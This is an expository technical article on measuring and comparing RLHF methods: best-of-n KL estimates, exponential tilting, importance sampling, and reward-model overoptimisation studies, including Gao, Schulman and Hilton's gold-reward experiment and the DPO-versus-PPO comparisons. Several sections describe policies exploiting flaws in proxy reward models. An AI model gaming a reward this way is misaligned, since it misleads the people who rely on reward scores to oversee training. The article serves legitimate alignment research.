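The formula is inexact when the same response can appear more than once among the n draws. On the scale of u, each response occupies an interval from a to b whose width is its probability under the reference policy. Best-of-n returns that response with probability bⁿ − aⁿ. The integral above gives more weight to the top of the interval than to the bottom, although both correspond to the same response. Treating all points in the interval as one outcome cannot increase the KL divergence, so the true divergence is at most the value the formula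 gives.

Beirami and colleagues show how large the error can be using a model with two equally likely responses, whose rewards are 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of returning the better response approaches 1. The policy's divergence from the reference policy therefore approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, whereas the formula's value increases without limit. The win rate approaches 75%, because the reference policy also gives the better response half the time and those ties count as half a win.

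A plot that uses the formula therefore stretches the best-of-n curve to the right, which can make a tie look like a win for the trained policy. Suppose a trained policy in the two-response example gives the better response 98% of the time, and so wins 74% of comparisons, at a divergence of 0.60 nats. On the plot, best-of-n wins only about 71% at that divergence, so the trained policy seems better. But neither method has an advantage, since best-of-6 actually wins slightly more than 74% at 0.61 nats. The error always runs in this direction, so it can't explain published results in which best-of-n beat a trained policy at equal KL. It could explain results in which the trained policy narrowly won, and those are worth rechecking.

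The size of the error depends on how often responses repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most

2n(n − 1) Σ π_ref(y|x)²

where the sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical. For n = 128 the multiplier is 32,512, so this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 nats only if two draws match less than about three times in a million. They also prove a lower bound on the error. If ε is the reference probability of the highest-reward response, the error is at least about log(nε) once n is large, so it grows without limit.

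The formula is probably accurate on TL;DR, because Reddit summaries run to dozens of tokens and rarely repeat word for word. It may be less accurate on dialogue, where some messages have one obvious answer. When Beirami and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 9B prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

They propose an estimator that needs only the reference probability ε of the response that best-of-n actually returned. Let q = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that a response with this probability appears at least once in n draws. The estimate is

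q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n]

The estimator treats the returned response as though it were the best one possible. The first term counts it as a single block of probability, and the second applies the usual integral to everything below it. When nε is tiny, the estimate is close to the old formula, and when nε is large it approaches log(1/ε). An experimenter averages it over many prompts and draws. For the two-response model it gives these results:

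| n | True KL | Formula | Estimator | True win rate | n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 74.8% | 88.9% |
| 128 | 0.69 | 3.86 | 0.69 | 75.0% | 99.2% |

Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the formula. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. This held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. The estimate can be noisy when a rare, high-reward response appears in only some sets of draws.

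### From a strong baseline to the best possible policy

Best-of-n is a useful minimum standard for a trained policy. In the example with responses A, B and C, where β was 1, the reference policy had an objective of 0.70 and the optimum was 1.03. Best-of-3 returns the three responses with probabilities 0.125, 0.387 and 0.488, which gives an average reward of 1.36, a divergence of 0.36 nats and an objective of 1.00. A trained policy with an objective of 0.95 would clearly improve on the reference policy but still be worse than drawing three responses and keeping the best.

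Best-of-n does not always reach the highest reward possible at a given KL divergence from the reference model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose reference probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and a much higher reward for the rarest. Best-of-n stays well inside the reward-KL frontier until n reaches about 50. Theory gives some reason to expect better results on long texts. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the frontier as responses get longer, but the proof assumes that tokens are independent and that rewards add up token by token. Neither is true of language models. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) takes up the more realistic case in which each token depends on earlier ones.

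An absolute standard has to come from π*. Yang and colleagues prove that π* is the only policy with the highest reward at its level of KL divergence. The optimality-gap formula then implies that a policy lies within d/β nats of π* if its reward is within d of π*'s and its KL divergence from the reference policy is no greater.

Nobody can write π* down for a real language model, but sampling can approximate it. The method is *exponential tilting*. Draw S responses from the reference policy, score each one, and give response i the weight

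w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

The weighted pool approximates π*. Its average reward is Σ w_i r_i, and its divergence from the unweighted pool is Σ w_i log(S w_i). The average of exp(r_i/β) over the pool estimates Z(x), the normalising constant in the formula for π*, so β times the logarithm of that average estimates the highest possible value of the objective. Subtracting a trained policy's objective value from this maximum estimates its optimality gap.

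The same pool works for every β, because changing β only changes the weights. Recomputing the weights for a range of β values traces the whole estimated frontier. The pool also yields best-of-n results for every n up to S. OpenAI describes an estimator that averages over all subsets of size n instead of running best-of-n repeatedly.

*Soft best-of-n* also turns the weights into a policy, by drawing n responses and returning one at random with the weights as the probabilities. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that this policy's distance from π* is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/n nats. By this bound, 139 samples are enough to come within 0.01 nats at β = 0.5, but about 550,000 are needed for the same guarantee at β = 0.1. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, found in both theory and experiments that when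 the reward model is poor, soft best-of-n suffers less from overoptimisation than always taking the top-scoring response.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, applied tilting on a large scale. They drew 8,192 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 128 test prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. They scored the responses with proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a hidden 70-billion-parameter gold model. They then computed the weighted gold reward and the KL divergence exactly on each pool, and ran best-of-n on the same responses. Their aim was a scaling law for the amount of preference data, which fitted about equally well with either method.

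The prompts were general chat, about a third of them on coding, so the procedure carries over to TL;DR and HH but the numbers don't. The pools contain about a million responses, roughly as many as a standard PPO run on TL;DR generates. PPO has to generate new responses for each new β or reward model, while the existing pools can be reused with new weights or new scores.

### Why a finite pool fails at high KL

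Tilting is exact on each pool but not for the language model. A pool of 8,192 responses cannot show a divergence above log 8,192 ≈ 9.0 nats, however small β is. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the highest-scoring response in the pool, and tilting becomes best-of-8,192. The true π* can keep moving towards better responses outside the pool.

This is a problem of *importance sampling*, which estimates averages under one distribution from samples of another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed is roughly exp(KL), where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the one sampled. Estimates are accurate with many more samples than this and can be badly wrong with far fewer. The result holds when the log ratio of the two probabilities does not vary too much under the target. *Beyond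 exponential tilting* (2026) restates exp(KL) as the critical threshold for rare events and derives an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

For a target at 5 nats, exp(KL) is about 150, so 8,192 responses should be plenty. At 10 nats, exp(KL) is 22,000. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues ended at 18 nats, and a target at that distance would need around 66 million responses for each prompt.

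The relevant divergence is that of π*, which may be much larger than that of the trained policy. If the rewards for a prompt followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, π* would lie σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy. With σ = 1, that is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 200 nats at β = 0.05, the usual setting on TL;DR. Real reward models give very high scores less often than a normal distribution implies, so the actual divergence is probably lower, but it could easily be too large for any pool of samples to cover.

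The estimated optimum can be far too low when high-reward responses are rare. As an extreme case, let β be 0.05, and suppose that almost every response has a reward of 0 while one in a million has a reward of 1. That rare response has a weight e²⁰ ≈ 485 million times as large as the others, so π* returns it more than 99% of the time, and the best possible objective is 0.31. A pool of 8,192 responses has less than a 1% chance of containing it. Without it, every weight is equal and the estimated optimum is 0. A PPO policy that always gave the rare response would have an objective of 0.31, so it would appear to do far better than the optimum when it had only matched it.

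In general, the pool's estimate of Z(x) is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. This lowers the estimated optimum and makes the trained policy's optimality gap look smaller than it is. A clearly negative gap shows that the pool is inadequate, but a small positive gap may mean either that the policy is close to optimal or that the pool missed responses that contribute heavily to Z(x).

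The standard error, the usual check on a sampling estimate, is unreliable here. If all the sampled weights are small, their variance is small too, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that an arbitrarily poor estimate can pass a test based on this variance. They recommend calculating the largest weight as a share of the total, averaging that share over repeated samples, and accepting the estimate if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. This check catches many failures, because one or two responses often carry most of the weight in an inadequate sample. But it would miss the one-in-a-million response, because a pool without it has perfectly even weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample.

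Changing where the samples come from helps more than improving the check. The number of samples needed depends on how far π* diverges from the distribution they are drawn from, which need not be the reference policy. An experimenter can sample from the trained policy π and correct for the change by multiplying each weight by π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). If training has gone well, π is much closer to π* than π_ref is, so far fewer samples are enough. After poor training, samples from π may miss the same high-reward responses that were missing from the reference policy's pool.

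## The 2022 experiment with a known true reward

Sampling methods help to show how well a policy optimises the proxy reward, but not whether the proxy is accurate. Human judges can test that, as they did for Stiennon and colleagues, but a detailed curve needs many labels, especially when the differences between policies are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They could then measure the true reward of every policy at every stage of optimisation just by running that model.

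### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, its 2022 project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. A policy generated two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher gold reward was labelled as preferred. The team made 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against these proxies with PPO and best-of-n, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model. They shifted and rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the gold reward had a standard deviation of one.

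The prompts were general instructions, not Reddit posts or HH conversations, so the study's KL divergences do not carry over to those tasks. The same design can still be used for them, because it needs only prompts, a policy to answer them and a scorer good enough to stand in for human raters. TL;DR and HH both have public human labels for training that scorer. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) applied the design to both datasets, with gold models of 13 billion parameters and proxies of 7 billion. It also flipped 30% of the labels at random to mimic disagreement among human annotators. The proxies reached 76% accuracy on TL;DR validation data and 69% on HH.

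Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the experiment with open models and a public set of instructions, and obtained similar trends. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies 7 million to 1.3 billion, and their gold model 7 billion. Even with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, they found overoptimisation difficult to observe under best-of-n unless they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. A proxy trained on clean synthetic labels may therefore look safer to optimise than one trained on human labels.

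A gold model also has faults. One prompt in the 2022 study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy reward (0.90 against 0.23) but a gold reward of −0.34. This is overoptimisation as the experiment defines it. But best-of-30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored that at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

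The experiment measures how much a policy loses by optimising a learned copy of a reward instead of the reward itself. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. In a forum post also titled *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao adds that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of choosing the right objective.

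### Two formulas for the rise and fall of gold reward

With both methods, gold reward rose at first and later fell. The team plotted it against d = √KL. They chose the square root because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so a change twice as large produces about four times the divergence. Two formulas fitted the curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

PPO: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

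R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. (The paper writes them as α and β, but this β has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.)

For best-of-n, a is the gold reward gained per unit of d at the start of optimisation, and b sets how quickly that rate falls as d increases. Gold reward peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), then returns to zero at d = a/b. If a better reward model halves b, the peak is twice as high and occurs at four times the KL divergence.

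For PPO, a is the gold reward at a divergence of 1 nat, because log 1 is zero. Gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b times d. The loss term grows with d log d instead of d², so gold reward declines more gradually. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very light optimisation. The team tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixed the slope but made predictions substantially worse at high KL.

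Gao and colleagues link the coefficients to two ways a proxy can go wrong. In the first, the proxy is the gold reward plus random noise, so a very high proxy reward is probably due partly to noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, an extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average. Gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The team attributes the gap between a and the slope of the proxy curve to this kind of error.

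The team suggests that the fall instead occurs because optimisation moves the policy towards responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. The coefficient b mostly reflects this failure, and it shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. For PPO, a is nearly the same for proxies of all sizes. However, Gao conceded to a reader of the forum post that only part of the noise effect separates cleanly from the rest.

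The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and only then ran best-of-60,000, at about 10 nats. The formula predicted the new results well. The PPO formula also extrapolated well from low to high KL, but this was a weaker test because the team had already seen the high-KL data when choosing the formula.

Later results on TL;DR confirm the overall shape but not the exact formula. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies with DPO and two related methods that use different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at three model sizes and seven KL coefficients. In place of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's summaries to the dataset's own. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, although these methods have no separate reward model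 to exploit. With the loosest KL constraints, policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The PPO formula fit the curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the PPO formula. An appendix reports similar trends on HH.

### The winner depends on where the comparison is made

In the 2022 experiment, PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. Its gold reward also peaked at a higher KL and a higher value. In *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, Lambert puts the difference in KL at about a factor of ten. Gao and colleagues attribute it to how the methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. PPO builds each update on the previous one, and without a KL penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of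 the number of steps.

Made-up coefficients show what this does to a ranking. Let a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.4 and b = 0.12 for PPO. The formulas then give these gold rewards:

| KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 25 | Too many samples | 1.03 |
| 106 | Too many samples | 1.24 (peak) |

Which method wins depends on where their two curves are compared. At a KL budget of 4 nats, best-of-n wins easily. At 9 nats, PPO is slightly ahead, but only because best-of-n is past its peak. When each method is stopped at its own peak, PPO leads by 1.24 to 1.00.

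Comparing peaks makes sense for a developer who only wants the best responses, while a fixed KL budget suits one who has other reasons to stay near the reference policy, such as preserving abilities that the reward doesn't measure. But finding the peak requires the gold reward. With real human preferences, the experimenter must either pay for judgments at many checkpoints or trust an LLM judge.

The two methods' curves looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL. PPO at first needed more proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. This comparison requires both methods to optimise the same reward model, so it can't be used for a direct comparison with DPO.

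These results don't show that PPO optimises the RLHF objective poorly, because its KL coefficient was zero in these runs and nothing in its training discouraged divergence from the starting policy. The team also left most PPO settings at their defaults and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

### Equal KL is not equal optimisation

Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms optimise. They accept its use within one method, where it gave them smooth and repeatable curves. For example, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL when they optimised the same proxy.

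One of their two reasons is that a policy can change in ways that add KL without affecting either reward. Suppose a summary involves ten independent choices between two equally good wordings, and the reference policy picks each wording half the time. A policy that always makes the same ten choices has a KL of log 1,024 ≈ 6.9 nats from the reference policy. Best-of-1,024, which samples 1,024 responses and keeps the best, has a KL of at most 5.9 nats. Measured by KL, the policy with fixed wording therefore appears more heavily optimised than best-of-1,024.

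The other reason is that a small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL, because KL is an average over responses and gives little weight to changes in rare ones. For example, if a policy gives a disastrous response to one prompt in a thousand, and training raises this to one in twenty, the divergence can be as low as 0.15 nats.

The second reason is hard to dispute. The first is a claim about what could happen, and the experiment did not show that PPO's extra KL came from changes of this kind. In the conference version, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) softened the claim from "There exist" to "There may exist". Either way, the two methods reached the same gold reward at very different KL, which is the observation behind the warning. OpenAI had written that "not all nats are equal" in its post on Goodhart's law, a few months before the paper.

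Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, add a further objection. KL measures distance from the starting policy, but a reward model becomes unreliable far from its own training data, and the two distances can differ. They sorted the responses produced during training by whether the reward model's training data supported every token in its context, then paired each response with one from the starting policy. The proxy and gold models ranked the pair the same way 76% of the time when the response was supported, but only 58% of the time when it was not. A policy could therefore reach a large KL without much harm if its responses stayed supported, or start to exploit the reward model's errors at a small KL if they did not.

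Published KL figures may not be on the same scale. Coste and colleagues used the standard formula for best-of-n, but for PPO they averaged half the squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities. That average matches the KL divergence only when the policies are close, so their PPO runs at a reported KL of 150 can't be plotted on the same axis as their best-of-n runs, which stop at 8.4.

These arguments are reasons not to use KL as a measure of how hard an algorithm has optimised. The RLHF objective instead uses KL as a penalty, and it penalises every nat equally, including those from pointless changes of wording. If two methods reach the same proxy reward but one has ten times the KL, that one does worse on the objective for any positive KL coefficient. The reward-KL frontier is therefore still a fair test of how well a method optimises the objective. However, two policies at the same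 KL may not be equally close to overoptimisation, and this caution also applies to later studies that compare online and offline training at the same KL.

### The KL penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty in the RLHF objective did not increase gold reward at a given KL, as it should if it protected against overoptimisation. They trained PPO policies with several KL coefficients, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and the curves of gold reward against KL overlapped. A larger coefficient made the policy settle at a lower KL, but an unpenalised run had about the same gold reward when it reached that KL. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early.

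By contrast, penalised policies had a higher proxy reward at a given KL, as one would expect from an algorithm trained to limit KL. Their gold reward was not measurably higher, so the gap between the two scores widened. For this reason the team left the penalty out of its other PPO runs.

The penalised policies optimised the RLHF objective better, since they got more proxy reward for the same KL. A benchmark that ranked policies by the objective would therefore put them ahead, even though they would tie with the unpenalised policies on gold reward.

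*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the finding may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. Leo Gao told readers he was less confident in it than in the paper's other results. The overlap had not appeared in some other settings, although it had appeared again in other environments. Gao guessed that penalised and unpenalised policies differ on the proxy but agree on gold reward because penalised runs take many more steps to reach the same KL, and those steps may exploit the proxy in some additional way. PPO's clipping also slows movement away from the starting policy, and the team does not know why it seems to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty.

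Even if the KL penalty only acts as early stopping, it can be useful, because a developer without a gold reward can't see when to stop. But its size is hard to choose. Coste and colleagues found that with a single reward model and noisy labels, a KL coefficient of 0.2 was needed to eliminate overoptimisation, and this significantly reduced the final gold reward. They then trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and gave the policy either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With these scores, a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated overoptimisation with no notable loss of gold reward.

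The five reward models also differed in how easily they were overoptimised, and their validation losses did not predict the differences. The model with the highest loss was not overoptimised under best-of-n, while others with lower losses were. So two laboratories that train reward models to the same accuracy on the same data may see gold reward peak at different points. Comparing algorithms on a single reward model does not capture this variation.

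### How much optimisation the preference data can support

The amount of preference data also affects the peak. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Above that number, more data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the gold reward unchanged, whereas one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The coefficients a and b did not vary with the amount of data in any simple way, so the study produced no law for that relationship.

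In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed that the best attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget.

The derivation uses a simplified model with a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of these responses are suitable answers. The starting policy chooses among the suitable answers independently of their rewards, and the M comparisons are the only information available for improving on it.

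The KL budget K gives one upper bound on the average gain. By a standard inequality, for any t > 0, t times the average gain is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(t × gain) under the starting policy. With normal rewards, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so the average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data give the other. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and nothing is known about the rest, which are therefore worth only the average. The most a policy can do is pick the best of the responses that appear in the data and suit the prompt, of which there are about 2pM at most. The expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by no more than σ√(2 log N). Together the two arguments give

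gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a policy that come within a factor of about √2 of this limit when K and M are large. They compare every pair among roughly √(2M) responses, which gives the full ranking of those responses. The growth rate is the same with noisy labels, but the guaranteed gain shrinks as the noise increases.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling on the gain only slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises log(1 + 2pM) from 7.1 to 13.3, and the ceiling by only 37%. The theory also predicts that the gold reward levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it falls. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models make confident errors about unfamiliar responses,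 so exceeding the budget can lower the gold reward.

To test the law, the team had its 70-billion-parameter gold model label 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 prompts. It then trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The team used its pools of sampled responses to find each proxy's peak gold reward under best-of-n and tilting, and checked which function of M best described the peaks.

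For the smallest proxy with exact labels and best-of-n, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all the settings, including runs in which noise changed about a third of the labels, √log M explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% in the first setting and did slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, although √log M fit better for the larger proxies. The two functions are hard to distinguish with these data because each is almost a linear function of the other over this range of M.

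Two other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to PPO or DPO. The team enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, so the benefit may come partly from the variety of prompts as well as the number of comparisons. They also trained no policies, and instead used best-of-n and tilting, which both reach a given reward at low KL. The size of the pools limited both methods to a KL of about 9 nats.

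Still, the theory and both sets of experiments all suggest that a sensible KL budget depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the budget should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons should raise it by about 2.3 nats. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Because p is unknown for real prompts, the law can be used to adjust a budget but not to choose the initial one.

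It also assumes that the policy uses KL efficiently. OpenAI reported in 2022 that, in reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation, the true objective typically began to fall at around 10 nats. Labellers still rated the main policies of Stiennon and colleagues well at 14 and 18 nats. A PPO run that needs ten times the KL of best-of-n for the same gain may have to go well past the theoretical budget to get the full benefit of its reward model.

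Collecting new comparisons during training should also extend the useful range. Gao and colleagues applied their PPO formula to the case where developers train a new reward model at each of k equally spaced stages. If a and b stay the same and the distances d add up across stages, the peak gold reward and the distance at which it occurs are both k times as large, so the KL at the peak is k² times as large. They did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when k is large.

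## The DPO paper and the re-run of its PPO baseline

Many later papers on RLHF algorithms copy the design that Rafailov and colleagues used to test DPO. They plotted reward against KL divergence on film reviews, where they knew the true reward, and had GPT-4 judge win rates on TL;DR and HH, where the true reward is unknown. DPO beat PPO on film reviews and in most TL;DR comparisons, but they had no working PPO policy to test on HH. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, then tuned PPO themselves and concluded that PPO was better. The two papers never compared the algorithms on the same task, so their conclusions conflict less directly than they seem to. Most of their evidence also concerns the quality of the responses rather than how well either algorithm optimises the RLHF objective.

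### Film reviews with a known reward

The policy in the film-review experiment was GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. Its task was to continue a review in a positive tone from the first two to eight tokens. For the preference data, the fine-tuned model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The sentiment classifier that supplied the true reward ranked the four, which gives six pairs per opening and 150,000 in total.

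DPO trained on these pairs directly, while PPO trained against a reward model fitted to them. The team also ran PPO-GT (for "ground truth"), a version of PPO that used the classifier's score as its reward and so had no reward-model errors to exploit. They tried PPO-GT both with a public library's default settings and in their own implementation, which used normalised rewards, further tuning and larger batches.

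The sweep had 22 runs. DPO ran with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. (PPO programs typically adjust β during training to keep the measured KL near the target.) The remaining runs tested simpler baselines. One of these, unlikelihood training, raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without weighting the pairs as DPO does. On TL;DR, the model trained this way wrote summaries that consisted mostly of the word "when".

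Every 100 steps until convergence, the team measured each policy's average true reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL, beating PPO-GT as well as ordinary PPO.

The win over PPO-GT is the more surprising of the two. At any β, the exact optimum for the true reward has the highest reward that any policy can reach at its KL. If PPO-GT had found that optimum, DPO could at best have tied. PPO-GT must therefore have fallen short of it by at least the distance between the two curves.

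The result does not show why PPO did worse. PPO may be badly suited to the problem, or a better run might have closed the gap. Rafailov and colleagues had modified the library's version of PPO to improve its performance, so they knew that the settings mattered, but nobody knows how much more it could have improved. The result also does not show that DPO was close to the ideal frontier, because DPO could have beaten a weak baseline without being close to it. Exponential tilting could have provided an independent standard. It needs on the order of exp(3) ≈ 20 samples per opening at 3 nats and about 400 at 6 nats, which takes little compute with a model as small as GPT-2 large.

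DPO's result is more impressive given how the team labelled the pairs. Bradley-Terry annotators sometimes choose the response with the lower reward, especially when the two rewards are close. The team instead always labelled the continuation with the higher classifier score as preferred, so the labels gave the order of the continuations but no direct information about the size of the gaps. DPO therefore could not have recovered the classifier's scores from the labels, except by luck, and its target was the optimum for a somewhat different reward. It still achieved more true reward per nat of KL divergence than an algorithm trained directly on the true reward.

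The sweep compares only frontiers. A PPO run with a target KL has no fixed β, so the results don't show which algorithm reaches a higher objective value at the same β.

### Win rates on TL;DR and HH

On TL;DR, every trained method started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with those in the test set. DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO about 57%, each at a sampling temperature of 0. DPO's best result also beat best-of-n's. The team had barely tuned DPO's β, which was 0.5, and thought the result might understate what DPO could do. They also tried both policies on news articles, which neither had seen in training, and DPO's win rate was 36% to PPO's 26%.

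The PPO baseline may have been weak. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy in the 2020 summarisation study won 70% of comparisons with Reddit users' summaries, or 65% after correction for length. That study used human judges and a different starting model, so this is only weak evidence. But a PPO policy with a win rate four percentage points higher would have tied with DPO.

For HH, Rafailov and colleagues had no usable PPO policy. They tried a 6-billion-parameter PPO model that a third party had trained on the dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the base Pythia-2.8B model. They used best-of-128 instead, because it optimises the same reward as PPO and because of their results on TL;DR. The substitution is doubtful, since PPO could have done better than best-of-128 if run well, or much worse if run badly. Best-of-128 stays within 3.86 nats of the reference policy,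 and in the 2022 experiment with a gold reward, PPO eventually reached a higher peak than best-of-n by moving much further from that policy.

DPO matched or beat best-of-128, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose responses GPT-4 preferred to those the crowdworkers had chosen. This is good evidence that DPO is useful on HH, but it doesn't show how DPO compares with PPO.

The HH comparison had errors in both the dataset's preferred responses and GPT-4's judgments. The preferred response to "what is 7 plus 2" was "11". DPO's answer was nine, followed by a long invented account of "arithmatic prefixes". GPT-4 chose "11" and called it accurate.

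### Changing the temperature changes the policy

The 61% and 57% were measured at temperature 0, so they describe policies that neither algorithm had trained. A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and a program can divide these scores by a number T, the *temperature*, before converting them into probabilities. At T = 1 the probabilities are the ones the model learned. At other positive temperatures, a token with learned probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/T), so lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. At T = 0 the program always takes the likeliest token, so the policy gives only one response to each prompt.

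DPO's loss uses the probabilities at T = 1, and PPO's KL penalty uses those at the temperature of its training samples, usually 1 or a little lower. The KL divergence that each algorithm reaches is therefore that of a policy near T = 1. A win rate at T = 0 measures a different policy, which has a different KL.

In the example with responses A, B and C, the optimum for β = 1 gives C 53% of the time. If each response is a single token, the same model at T = 0 always gives C. Its win rate against the original optimum is 74%, but its KL divergence rises from 0.32 to 1.61 nats and its objective falls from 1.03 to 0.39. An experimenter who reported the objective at T = 1 and the win rate at T = 0 would be describing the best and worst policies in the table as if they were one policy.

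With real summaries, the KL divergence from the reference policy can be large at T = 0. The policy gives only one response, so the divergence is minus the logarithm of that response's reference probability. For a 30-token summary whose tokens each had a reference probability of one half, this is 30 log 2 ≈ 21 nats. The same calculation applies to the reference policy itself, so at T = 0 a supervised model with no RLHF diverges substantially from the same model at T = 1.

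Rafailov and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 and found that PPO was far more sensitive to it than DPO. At high temperatures PPO could do as badly as the base model. DPO's lead was larger at temperatures closer to 1, where sampling follows the trained policy, so comparing the methods at T = 0 did not favour DPO. But stability across temperatures is not a sign of good optimisation, because a policy that puts almost all its probability on one response also hardly changes with temperature, and it may have a high KL divergence from the reference model. The paper reports no KL divergences for TL;DR or HH, so its results don't rule out this explanation.

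### GPT-4 against human judges

To check whether GPT-4 was a fair judge of summaries, the team recruited 25 volunteers, most of them Stanford students. The volunteers compared summaries from three sources with those of PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the summaries with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to choose the summary that better covered the post's most important points. The concise prompt added the criteria that a good summary leaves out unimportant details and is "both precise and concise".

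| Against PPO at T = 0 | DPO, T = 0.25 | Supervised model, T = 0.25 | PPO, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
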